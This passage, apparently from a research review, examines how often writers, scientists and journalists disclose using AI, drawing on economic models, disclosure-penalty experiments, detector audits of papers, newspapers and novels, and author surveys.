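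If that loss is severe, the population settles with half the people using AI, and AI users' contributions are then worth 3.5. Each AI user saves 0.5 in costs and gives up 0.5 of their own benefit, so no one has a reason to switch. But the partner also loses 0.5 and saves nothing. The average payoff is 2.25, compared with 2.5 without AI. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare in tasks of this type, where people would do the work even without AI and some still do it by hand.

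Nobody in this game declares or conceals anything, but honest labels could reduce the loss, because its severity depends on how much AI output returns to training and labels would let model builders keep that output out. With the mild loss assumed elsewhere, everyone uses AI and the average payoff is 2.6, higher than without AI. The speed at which real models degrade is an assumption here.

### Models that reach different conclusions

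Cao (2026) is more pessimistic in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. In this model, someone who buys or judges work, such as an editor, checks how it was made only if the expected gain from checking exceeds the cost. That gain is the difference in value between careful human work and low-effort output, multiplied by how reliably a check can tell them apart.

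Suppose a carefully written essay is worth $100 to a magazine and a generated one $60. A check costs $25 and is only 50% reliable, so the expected gain from checking is $20, half the difference in value. The editor therefore doesn't check and pays every writer the average value. If 90% of submissions are careful work, that average is $96. If 50% are, it is $80, and a writer who needs $85 to cover the work gives up. Each departure lowers the average and drives out more writers, a process economists call adverse selection. Cao argues that this also raises the risk of model collapse, because the next models train on what remains.

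Cao agrees with Wu, Zhang and Mehra that checking will fade as AI improves, but they judge the result differently. Wu and colleagues count what audiences enjoy and what platforms and creators earn, so good AI work that replaces human work can be a gain. Cao also counts the skill people build by doing the work, which a price based on the finished item does not reflect.

Cao's evidence shows that checks lapse when there is too much to read, but not that careful authors are leaving. One check of 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, found at least 50 with fabricated citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Cao's example from the law suggests that the decline can be stopped. Courts punished lawyers for citations that AI had made up, and lawyers now check before they file.

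Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu are more optimistic about labels. According to the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026), they modeled a market in which mediocre AI content clogs recommendation systems and makes good work hard to find. In this market, clear labels help audiences find professional work, and the platform benefits because fewer people give up on it. In the model of Wu, Zhang and Mehra, audiences never have to search, so a label can only lower an item's value. Labels are therefore more likely to benefit a platform where people struggle to find what they want. But the labels have to be accurate, and the search model does not explain how a platform would get honest labels from people who are worse off for using them.

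*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that pays a bonus for valuable items whatever their origin, so it needs neither declarations nor detectors. Creators can work by hand at a cost and make something that suits their own niche, or use AI for free and get a random draw from what the AI tends to make. AI output is therefore plentiful in some niches and scarce in others. In an intermediate version of the model, doubling the supply in a niche cuts the earnings of each item there by 29%, while halving it raises them by 41%. With the bonus, more creators work by hand, the platform's profit rises, and less AI content ends up in future training data.

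The scheme works because AI users in the model cannot aim for the niches that pay. Chaimanowong assumes that customizing AI output takes real effort and treats people who do it as a separate group. If a short prompt is enough to hit a well-paid niche, AI users get the bonus too. Chaimanowong also warns against paying creators for training data by volume unless the platform can control AI use, since some would submit large amounts of AI output to claim a bigger share.

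## Experiments on how people value work labelled as AI

Wu, Zhang and Mehra had to assume the size of the disclosure penalty, but other researchers have measured it by showing the same work to randomly assigned groups and telling each group something different about its origin. Any reliable difference in the ratings therefore comes from what people were told.

### Hans Zimmer and the music student

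Joel Carnevale, who studies management at Florida International University, and two colleagues played people a short piece of music supposedly written for a video game. They told some listeners that the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. They also told some listeners that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology." In *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (2026), Carnevale reports that this disclosure damaged both composers' reputations, even though listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had.

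In a second experiment, people judged an advertising employee with a reputation for creativity. Some read that the employee used AI for creative work, some that the employee used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings, some that the employee avoided AI because creativity should come from one's own thoughts, and some read nothing about AI. Disclosing AI use hurt the employee's reputation. FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026), a university news item about the study, reports that the harm was only slightly smaller when the employee limited AI to administrative tasks. People gave the employee no more credit for avoiding AI on principle than when AI wasn't mentioned.

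If that holds more widely, neither people who work by hand nor people who use AI gain anything by saying their work is human-made. Both do best to say nothing, so a corpus builder can learn very little from an author's silence. Lying becomes worthwhile mainly when somebody asks whether AI was used, as publishers and licensing platforms do.

### A small penalty that is hard to remove

Carnevale's article gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Raj, Berg and Seamans measured the size for creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a series of 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants read a poem or a piece of fiction, usually generated by ChatGPT, and rated it after being told that either an AI or a person had written it. Crediting an AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated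 Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In one experiment with 2,755 people, however, the AI credit lowered enjoyment but did not significantly change ratings of creativity or quality.

The researchers tried several ways to shrink the penalty, but none worked reliably. They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, had people first read an article about AI's impressive abilities, and asked some of them to judge objective quality instead of artistry.

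One of the last experiments used five human-written stories that had won a writing competition. Each of the 1,572 participants was told that an AI model had written the story, that a person had written it with an AI model, or that a person had written it. Appeal ratings were 0.393 points lower in the first group and 0.390 points lower in the second than in the third. Since people wrote all the stories, the penalty can't be just a reaction to weak machine prose. Writers who admit to some AI help also seem to lose about as much appeal as those who admit that a model wrote everything, so they have little reason to declare partial use.

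Raj and colleagues think the penalty comes from a loss of perceived authenticity. Whenever they asked about authenticity, people who believed AI was involved found the text less authentic, and the penalty disappeared once the researchers statistically controlled for perceived authenticity. They did not vary authenticity independently, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Bellaiche and colleagues had already studied similar effects in visual art in 2023. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label credited AI.

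### Trust in the person

In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire describes three experiments and a survey that compared people who created something with AI and people who did so with another human. Audiences did not reliably rate the work differently, but they judged the creators who had used AI more harshly and thought they had put in less effort. This could matter a great deal to freelancers, who need future commissions as well as the current one.

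Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, found that disclosing AI use lowered trust across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when people disclosed using AI only for proofreading, or explained that a human had reviewed the output.

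*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* reports a later experiment by the same pair, in which 94 people imagined that they worked in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director firing a coworker. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no mention of AI would trust him more about 63% of the time. With so few participants the estimate is rough, and the true gap could plausibly be between about 0.04 and 0.8 points.

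Software engineers also penalize each other for using AI. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code. Reviewers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. Requiring everyone to disclose AI use would therefore hurt some people more than others.

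People also expect this penalty, which matters because they have to decide whether to disclose their AI use before they know how others will react. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 people. They found that workers expect colleagues to think them less competent and motivated if they use AI, and that colleagues do.

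### Declaring AI use and being found out

People who keep quiet about using AI avoid the penalty only if nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when a third party exposed someone's AI use, for example with a detector. They conclude that disclosing it may be the better policy in the end.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compared early and late disclosure. They showed 1,500 US adults four health messages, on topics such as strep throat and melanoma, from the Instagram account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The researchers did not believe AI had made any of the messages. One group saw the messages labelled as AI-generated, a second saw them labelled as AI-edited, a third saw a statement that AI had not been used, and a fourth saw no statement. A fifth group read the messages first and was then told that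 AI had generated them.

Early disclosure made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. Late disclosure did not reduce learning, but it damaged trust in the CDC more and made the agency seem less transparent. The better choice therefore depends on what the sender wants. A health agency needs people to trust its next message. Someone selling a single essay cares more about how readers receive it, especially if the byline is invented and the seller has no reputation to lose.

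People seldom suspect AI unprompted. Long and colleagues found that people who saw no disclosure did not suspect AI, at least in messages of professional quality. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports the same for personal messages. Participants thought much less of a sender who admitted that AI had written the message. Those who were told nothing about AI formed almost the same impressions as those who knew that a human had written it. Even a reminder that AI might have written the message made only a modest difference. Almost half of the participants said they had used AI to write messages to others in the previous two weeks.

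Combining these results with the model from the last section gives a rough idea of when hiding AI use is profitable. The model's example assumes that a creator who is caught keeps 80% of what the same work would have earned with an honest label. If there is no other sanction and a label lowers a work's value by 6.2%, as in the creative writing experiments, hiding AI use is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below about 25%. If a label lowers the value by 20%, matching the loss of trust that graphic designers suffered, the threshold rises to about 56%. These thresholds treat a drop in ratings or trust as an equal drop in income, but they suggest that even a modest penalty for labelling makes hiding AI use profitable where creators are rarely caught.

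### Ratings and money

People who rate AI work lower do not always pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half of them believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. They held people to their answers, so anyone who exaggerated could lose money or time.

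Participants who knew that ChatGPT had written the story rated it moderately lower, by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents, on an average of about 18 cents, and by 0.04 minutes of work. They also spent almost the same time reading. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. These participants rated the story half a standard deviation lower if they knew that AI had written it, but made almost the same offers whether or not they knew.

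Passing the story off as Brown's therefore earned better reviews but no more money. The study was large enough that a big effect on payment is unlikely, though it could have missed a small one. Its main weakness is that people made their offers when they already wanted to know how the story ended. A label might have more effect on whether somebody picks up a book. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues also asked whether people would give up 10 cents to read another sample. The AI credit made no significant difference, but in that experiment it didn't significantly lower the story's appeal by itself either.

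The effect is clearer in hiring decisions. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), Reif and colleagues report a hiring task with real incentives in which participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and well suited to AI, and candidates who used AI seemed slightly better qualified for it. Frequent AI users were also less likely to see other users as lazy.

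On social media, labels seem to have even less effect on what people do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which labels that only identified content as AI barely changed whether people intended to engage with misleading posts.

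The wording of the label may also matter, although the evidence conflicts. Long and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people mostly take an AI label to mean complete automation. The penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. Schilke and Reimann's gentler disclosures did not remove the penalty, perhaps because people hold a professional to a higher standard than an anonymous poster.

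### Sales and careers

Much less evidence comes from the field. In January 2025, Abel and Johnson noted that nobody had studied how retailers' new labeling rules for AI books affect sales. Amazon reviews can't show this, because the readers in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* see no AI label and can only suspect that a book is AI-generated. The most direct field result is still that sales of unlabeled works rose on the art platform Du and colleagues studied.

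Cao notes that YouTube promises not to limit the audience or earnings of creators who disclose AI use, and that Spotify says it does not rank music lower because of responsible disclosure. If both keep to this, any loss from disclosing AI use has to come from audiences.

A rating difference of a few percent could also have a much larger effect in a real market than in an experiment. Most participants in these studies see only one work, but when someone is choosing between two similar novels at the same price, a slight preference for the unlabeled one could decide which they buy. However, many buyers will never notice the label, whereas experimenters make sure participants do.

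Effects on careers are even harder to study this way. Schilke and Reimann note that their 2026 paper covers first encounters between strangers. An editor who has worked with a writer for ten years might forgive an admission of AI use or feel betrayed. A short online experiment cannot capture a publisher canceling a contract or a writer losing commissions for years, and these may be the consequences people fear most when deciding what to disclose.

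The penalty may also shrink with time. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure causes distrust partly because AI use seems unusual, and that people may stop objecting once it is routine. The experiments by Raj and colleagues ended in June 2024, so their 6.2% figure may no longer be accurate, but the penalty did not go away during the 15 months they covered.

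## Audits comparing detected AI use with declared AI use

In the experiments, people who admitted using AI usually lost some trust or appeal. Audits show how often people admit it in ordinary working life. An auditor estimates how many texts in a large collection contain AI writing, then compares that estimate with the number whose writers declared it.

### How an audit works

Finding declarations of AI use is easier than detecting the use itself. Most declarations are a sentence or two in the methods or acknowledgments. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), for example, acknowledge in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* that Claude Fable 5.1 helped draft parts of the paper and that they substantially revised what it wrote. An auditor can search for such statements with a list of phrases and then check the matches.

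The auditor has to infer AI use from the text. They can run every text through a detector and count how many it flags, or they can measure word frequencies across thousands of texts without classifying each one. The second method relies on language models overusing certain words, such as "pivotal" and "delve".

Liang et al. (2025) describe a version of the second method that treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI text. Suppose "pivotal" accounts for 10 of every 100,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 110 in AI-written ones. If it accounts for 30 in this year's abstracts, the best guess is that 20% of the text came from a model, since 80% of 10 plus 20% of 110 is 30. An actual estimate uses all the adjectives and picks the mixture that best fits their frequencies.

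The result doesn't show whether any particular paper was written with AI. Scientists used these words before ChatGPT too, so a paper with several of them may have been written entirely by humans.

A related method, excess-word analysis, compares how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared without language models, which can only be estimated. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by an editor of the Open Journal of Astrophysics, quotes a recent preprint estimating that more than half of recent astronomy papers had AI help and that only a tiny fraction declare it. According to the preprint, every such estimate depends on the model used to predict what human writing would have looked like after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

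### Scientific papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) is the largest comparison of journal rules with what authors do. It covers the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals, or about 70%, required authors to disclose AI use. Another 1,529 had no policy on it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

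He and Bu used the mixture method to estimate AI use from the adjectives in the abstracts. They checked the trend with a list of 110 words typical of AI text, an excess-word analysis and a commercial detector. The first two tracked the main estimate almost perfectly. The detector, which they ran on only 30 abstracts a month, matched it less closely.

AI use grew from 2023 onward at about the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy. The difference in monthly growth was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). He and Bu conclude that the policies have not slowed AI adoption.

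That result is less surprising than it sounds, because most of the policies aren't meant to slow the growth in AI use. Of the journals that allow AI, nearly 97% allow it for writing and editing. Authors who disclose their AI use as required have no reason to use it less, so growth could be identical in the two groups even if everyone complied. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers in the policy group probably predate the rule, which may blur the comparison. The comparison covers only about 30 months, too few to detect a modest difference.

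Counting declarations is a better test of compliance. He and Bu obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, declared using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They estimate that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

Two-thirds of the declaring papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of journals had one, the policies seem to have had little effect on declarations either, although journals with a policy may not account for 70% of the papers in the full-text sample.

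The 40-to-1 ratio is rough. The sample included only 4,513 papers from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% means about 19 declarations. He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgments, while a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or through the submission system, where readers never see them. The ratio also compares the mixture method's estimate of how much text came from a model with the share of papers that declared AI use. If many authors each used a little AI, there would be more undeclared users than the ratio implies.

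Estimates of AI use in papers from 2025 vary widely:

- She, in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, ran articles from 13 major biomedical journals through Pangram, a commercial detector, and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of them.
- Siler tracked 228 words that became much more common after 2022 in 7.3 million articles from four publishers, and estimated that 57% of the 2025 articles showed AI influence, up from 12% in 2023.
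- Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated with colleagues that 89% of open-access biomedical papers did so by the end of 2025.

The audits cover different journals and define AI use differently. An author who asks a chatbot to smooth a few paragraphs may pick up some of its vocabulary without producing a passage that a detector flags. Estimates also depend on the method used. 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a report in China Science Daily, explains that Kobak's earlier method gave only a minimum, which was 13.5% for abstracts from 2024. The new method estimates actual use and puts the same year's abstracts at 31%. Kobak at first suspected a mistake in the new figures, but they held up when the team rechecked them. They are also in line with a 2025 survey in which 71% of researchers said they used AI to help them write.

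If 0.43% of papers declare AI use, the estimate by She implies that about 29 papers used AI for every one that declared it, and Siler's implies about 133. These studies cover different papers, so neither ratio is exact, but even the lowest estimate of use is far above the declared rate.

The gap between detected and declared AI use is smaller in dissertations. Gross and colleagues examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI writing in those filed before 2023, but found some in 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed AI use. But they found few universities whose AI policies explicitly covered dissertation research, so many of these students may never have been asked to disclose it.

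### Submissions and peer reviews

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) could check rejected manuscripts and reviewers' comments as well as published papers, because its submission system stores them all. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on submissions to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024.

They first measured the detector's false positive rate on text from before ChatGPT. Between 2021 and the third quarter of 2022, it flagged 0.22% of abstracts, 0.07% of methods sections and 0.03% of reviewer comments. In 2024 it flagged 23%, 10% and 4.8%. At the earlier error rate, no more than about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false positives, so detector error cannot explain the increase. The detector's error rate on human writing from 2024 could be somewhat higher, though, if scientists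 have started to imitate the AI prose they read.

Late in 2023 the AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewer comments then fell by more than 50%, "from 46 to 34", but a fall from 46 to 34 is only 26%. If the counts are right, the drop is small enough to be chance. It also didn't last, as the detector flagged 348 reviews in 2024, an average of 87 per quarter and more than twice the number in the quarter after the ban.

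Any reviewer who used AI in 2024 was breaking a rule, so few would have had reason to admit it. The JAMA Network's medical journals do allow authors to use AI, but since 2023 they have required authors to answer a question about it when submitting a manuscript. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) between September 2023 and May 2025. The share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period.

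JAMA's 2.7% is about 27 times the rate that He and Bu found in published papers, which suggests that more people declare AI use when a form asks them directly. Part of the difference is that JAMA's figure also includes data analysis and rejected manuscripts. Still, if JAMA's authors had used AI as often as the AACR's did in 2024, only about 12% of the users would have declared it. The rise to 4.2% doesn't necessarily mean that authors became more honest, because AI use was growing as well.

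A required question also changes what a missing declaration means. An author who says nothing because they overlooked a journal's guidelines has omitted information, but one who used AI to write a manuscript and answers "no" on the form has made a false statement, unless they believed their use didn't count.

### Newspapers

Newspapers rarely have anything like JAMA's question. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9.1% in total.

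The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. They found no AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. Of the other 14, 12 allowed AI and two prohibited it.

Based on the sample of 200 articles, the true share without a disclosure is probably between 93% and 98%. But the sample includes one article per newspaper, so a small weekly counts as much as a large chain title with hundreds of flagged stories. Some publishers do disclose AI use for particular kinds of article. Advance Publications, which owns several regional papers, discloses it for weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather coverage.

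Pangram seems to rarely flag human writing by mistake. Russell and colleagues also analyzed opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Pangram flagged only five of the 5,029 published before December 2022, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, about 1% of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be human-written. The rate might be higher for local papers, which differ from these opinion pages.

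The researchers also examined ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025 and whose earlier work was available. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before November 2022, then 15.7% of their articles in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. The researchers chose these reporters because of their flagged articles, so the percentages are weak evidence about other journalists. But the increase makes it unlikely that Pangram was simply flagging the reporters' natural style.

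A second detector, GPTZero, gave the same label as Pangram to 98% of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human, but to only 78% of 500 that Pangram had labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the two programs probably treat mixed text differently.

Some of Russell's co-authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram, and the company gave Gross and colleagues free credits and a discount. The study by She, the AACR audit and the largest audit of books also used Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a different tool.

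News archives are attractive to companies that build training corpora, and the flagged articles may add errors to the corpora as well as machine-written text. Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram labeled as AI-generated and 100 that it labeled as human, and found made-up or incorrect claims in 41 of the AI-labeled articles and five of the human-labeled ones.

### Self-published books

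Amazon requires self-publishing authors to disclose whether they used AI to generate text, and limits them to three new titles a day, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026). For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues obtained the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that went on sale between January 2023 and March 2026, by buying them, borrowing them from libraries or asking the writers. They then ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram.

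Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text in 2,880 of the novels (20%), including 2,168 in which it flagged more than half. It flagged a smaller amount in another 17% and none in the remaining 63%. None of the 14,419 novels had a disclosure about whether it contained AI writing.

The authors may still have followed Amazon's rule, because they declare AI use to Amazon, which doesn't show the declaration to readers. Only Amazon can compare what authors told it with what is in their books. Its spokesperson told Fortune that it works to "prevent, detect, and remove content" that violates its guidelines, but did not say how many authors declare AI use.

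The novels in the 20% group also vary. Pangram divides a text into short windows, and Chakrabarty and colleagues counted every window that it did not label human-written. A novel that a person wrote and a model heavily edited throughout could therefore end up in the same group as one generated from a single prompt. Their results don't depend much on the 25% threshold, since raising it to 40% would still leave 17% of the novels in the group.

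The sample excludes books that hardly sold, so the share of AI text among everything on Amazon could be quite different. Other genres might be more affected than fiction. Rogelberg cites a report by Originality.AI, which sells a detector, that flagged 63% of about 2,000 recent books on religion as probably AI-written. Two business school professors who studied 10 million Amazon titles expected AI to have affected romance novels most, but found the greatest effect on nonfiction (FlowingData, 2026).

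### Using the missing declarations as a filter

The audits give a rough idea of how much AI text would remain in a training corpus if a company that wanted only human writing removed every text that declares AI use. In the table, every declared item is assumed to contain AI text, and He and Bu's estimate is treated as a share of papers, as they treat it.

| Collection | Items with AI text | Items declaring AI use | AI share after removing declared items |
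|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers, early 2025 (He and Bu) | about 17% | 0.43% | about 17% |
| Newspaper articles, summer 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | 9.1% | about 0.3% | 8.8% |
| Dissertations, 2026 (Gross and colleagues) | 29% | under 5% | at least 25% |
| Self-published novels, 2023–2026 (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 20% | none | 20% |

In each case the filter removes very little of the AI text, so in these fields a missing declaration is almost no evidence that a human wrote the text.

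These audits don't measure how reliable explicit claims are, such as when authors tick a box on a licensing platform to confirm that they did not use AI. People may be more willing to stay silent than to sign a false statement. JAMA's question comes closest to such a claim, but nobody has published a comparison of the answers with detector scores for the same manuscripts.

### When a missing declaration is a lie

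Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, said of authors not declaring AI use, "I would describe it as a lie," and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. He was quoted in Bradford's article for The Scientist, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Glynn was responding to a suggestion by the researchers He and Bu that some authors are being cautious because they worry about how editors and reviewers will react.

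That is fair to an author who knew the rule, used AI in a way it covered, and said nothing. The audits can't show how many authors fit that description, because a detector shows at most that a model contributed to the text, not what the author was asked or how they understood the question.

Many authors were asked for less than a full declaration. IOP Publishing "encourages" authors to be transparent about AI, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). The Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions doesn't ask authors to declare AI use, because its staff can't check for it consistently. Some policies exempt "light editing". Glynn wants publishers to drop that exemption because nobody has defined where light editing ends. Under such a policy, an author who had a chatbot rewrite every sentence without changing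 the argument can believe they don't need to declare it.

This kind of use may be very common. Half of the JAMA authors who declared AI use said it was for language and editing, and only 8.2% said it was for drafting content. But these figures include only authors who chose to be open, and those who had a model write whole sections may be less likely to say so. telescoper, an editor who handles submissions, thinks even authors who declare AI use tend to understate it.

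The audits can't show how much of the hidden AI use is editing. Evanko and Di Natale say their detector could not distinguish newly generated text from text that AI had translated or edited. In the China Science Daily report, Andrew Gray of University College London says the same of current detection tools in general. The study by He and Bu found faster growth in AI use among authors from countries where English is not the main language, and AACR authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other AACR authors to use it. Translation and language polishing would explain that pattern well.

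Sometimes an author doesn't know that their text contains AI writing. Russell and colleagues describe a story in the Calexico Chronicle that Pangram classified as human-written, except for a quotation that probably came from a source who used AI. The newspaper can't declare AI use it doesn't know about, but the quotation still enters any corpus that includes the story.

### Why the audits can't show that rewards cause the silence

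None of these studies compares similar people who face different rewards for appearing to have done the work themselves. He and Bu compared journals with different rules, but publishing in either group helps a scientist's career about as much. Their data also can't distinguish authors who don't declare AI use because they expect a penalty from authors who never read the policy.

The book study comes closest to measuring what undeclared AI use earns, because the researchers had daily sales data. Novels with more than 25% flagged text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11.3% of the revenue. A few did very well, including one author's eight titles, which brought in $1.7 million in sales before Amazon took its share. Undeclared AI writing can therefore make money, but the study can't show whether these writers would have earned less if they had disclosed it, because none of the 14,419 books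 did and there were no openly labeled AI novels for comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that hiding AI use might give these books an advantage, but that they lack the data to conclude this.

The AACR audit found that journals rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review considerably more often than other manuscripts, regardless of where the authors worked. An author who suspected this would have a good reason not to declare AI use. But the editors may have rejected these manuscripts because they were weaker, without noticing the AI text. A journal would have to compare manuscripts of similar quality whose authors did and didn't declare AI use to find out whether declaring it hurts an author's chances.

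In local news, AI use may have more to do with saving time than with passing the text off as human-written. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones, and many small newspapers have few staff. If the newspaper has no AI policy and nobody asks, a reporter can leave out a disclosure without expecting to gain by it. Russell and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the intentions of any journalist or newspaper.

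Journals and retailers could run a much better test with information they already hold. JAMA's editors have both the manuscripts and authors' answers about whether they used AI. They could randomly promise some authors that reviewers and editors won't see the answer until after the decision, then check whether the promise makes authors whose text a detector flags more likely to admit using AI. Amazon could compare authors' declarations with the text and sales of their books, but it has been reluctant to release far simpler information. When the study of 10 million titles estimated that monthly e-book releases had tripled since ChatGPT, to more than 300,000, Amazon replied that its internal figures showed less growth, but would not share them.

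## Authors' own accounts and disputed books

Audits can't show why people don't disclose that they used AI, but researchers can ask them. However, someone who hides AI use from an editor may also hide it in a survey. Anonymity reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### How many people say they keep quiet

The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), is about attitudes to AI in general. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job*). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School.

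The researchers report that 57% of employees have used AI in non-transparent ways. In a press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne describes these employees as people who hide their use of AI and present its work as their own. Employees answered separate questions about the two behaviors. 61% had at some point avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. The 57% can't be the share who had done either, because it is lower than 61%, and it is probably an average of the two figures. All three figures include people who answered "rarely". Only 39% had presented AI content as their own "sometimes" or more often.

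The researchers think people may have underreported this behavior to look better, even though the survey was anonymous. The behavior includes sending a chatbot's memo under one's own name, and few memos reach the public web. Concealment at work is clearly common, but most of the text involved probably never enters a training corpus.

BookBub, a company that promotes books to readers, surveyed 1,229 authors anonymously for *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, and 94% of them had self-published at least one book. About 45% of respondents were using generative AI, and 74% of those users, or about a third of all respondents, did not tell their readers.

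The most common use of AI was research, which 81% of the AI users mentioned, followed by marketing and plotting, so the survey doesn't show that a third of these authors sell machine-written prose. One author said they didn't tell readers about using AI because it wrote none of the text. BookBub surveyed its own partners, so authors who run their writing as a business are probably overrepresented.

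Two other surveys found similar levels of use. In Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025), 42% of 291 fiction authors said they used AI at least sometimes. A third of British novelists use it, mainly for tasks such as looking up information, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

Academics say they disclose AI use far more often than the audits suggest. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), who work for the publisher Springer Nature, report a survey of about 1,000 researchers in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*. A third said they had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, while 39% overall and 70% in medicine said they always did.

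These answers are hard to reconcile with the declarations that He and Bu counted in papers. If 39% of the authors behind the roughly 17% of papers with AI text had declared it, about 6.6% of all papers would carry a declaration, some 15 times the 0.43% that do. Only editors see some declarations, but that probably explains just part of the gap, since JAMA asked authors directly and only 2.7% of manuscripts came with a declaration. Many respondents were probably describing what they think they should do rather than what they did.

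Other researchers admit to hiding AI use, or say they would. The journal *Nature* asked 5,229 academics in 2025 whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. According to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers said yes, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. Because the question combined using AI with not disclosing it, some of the 47% may have been thinking mainly of using AI.

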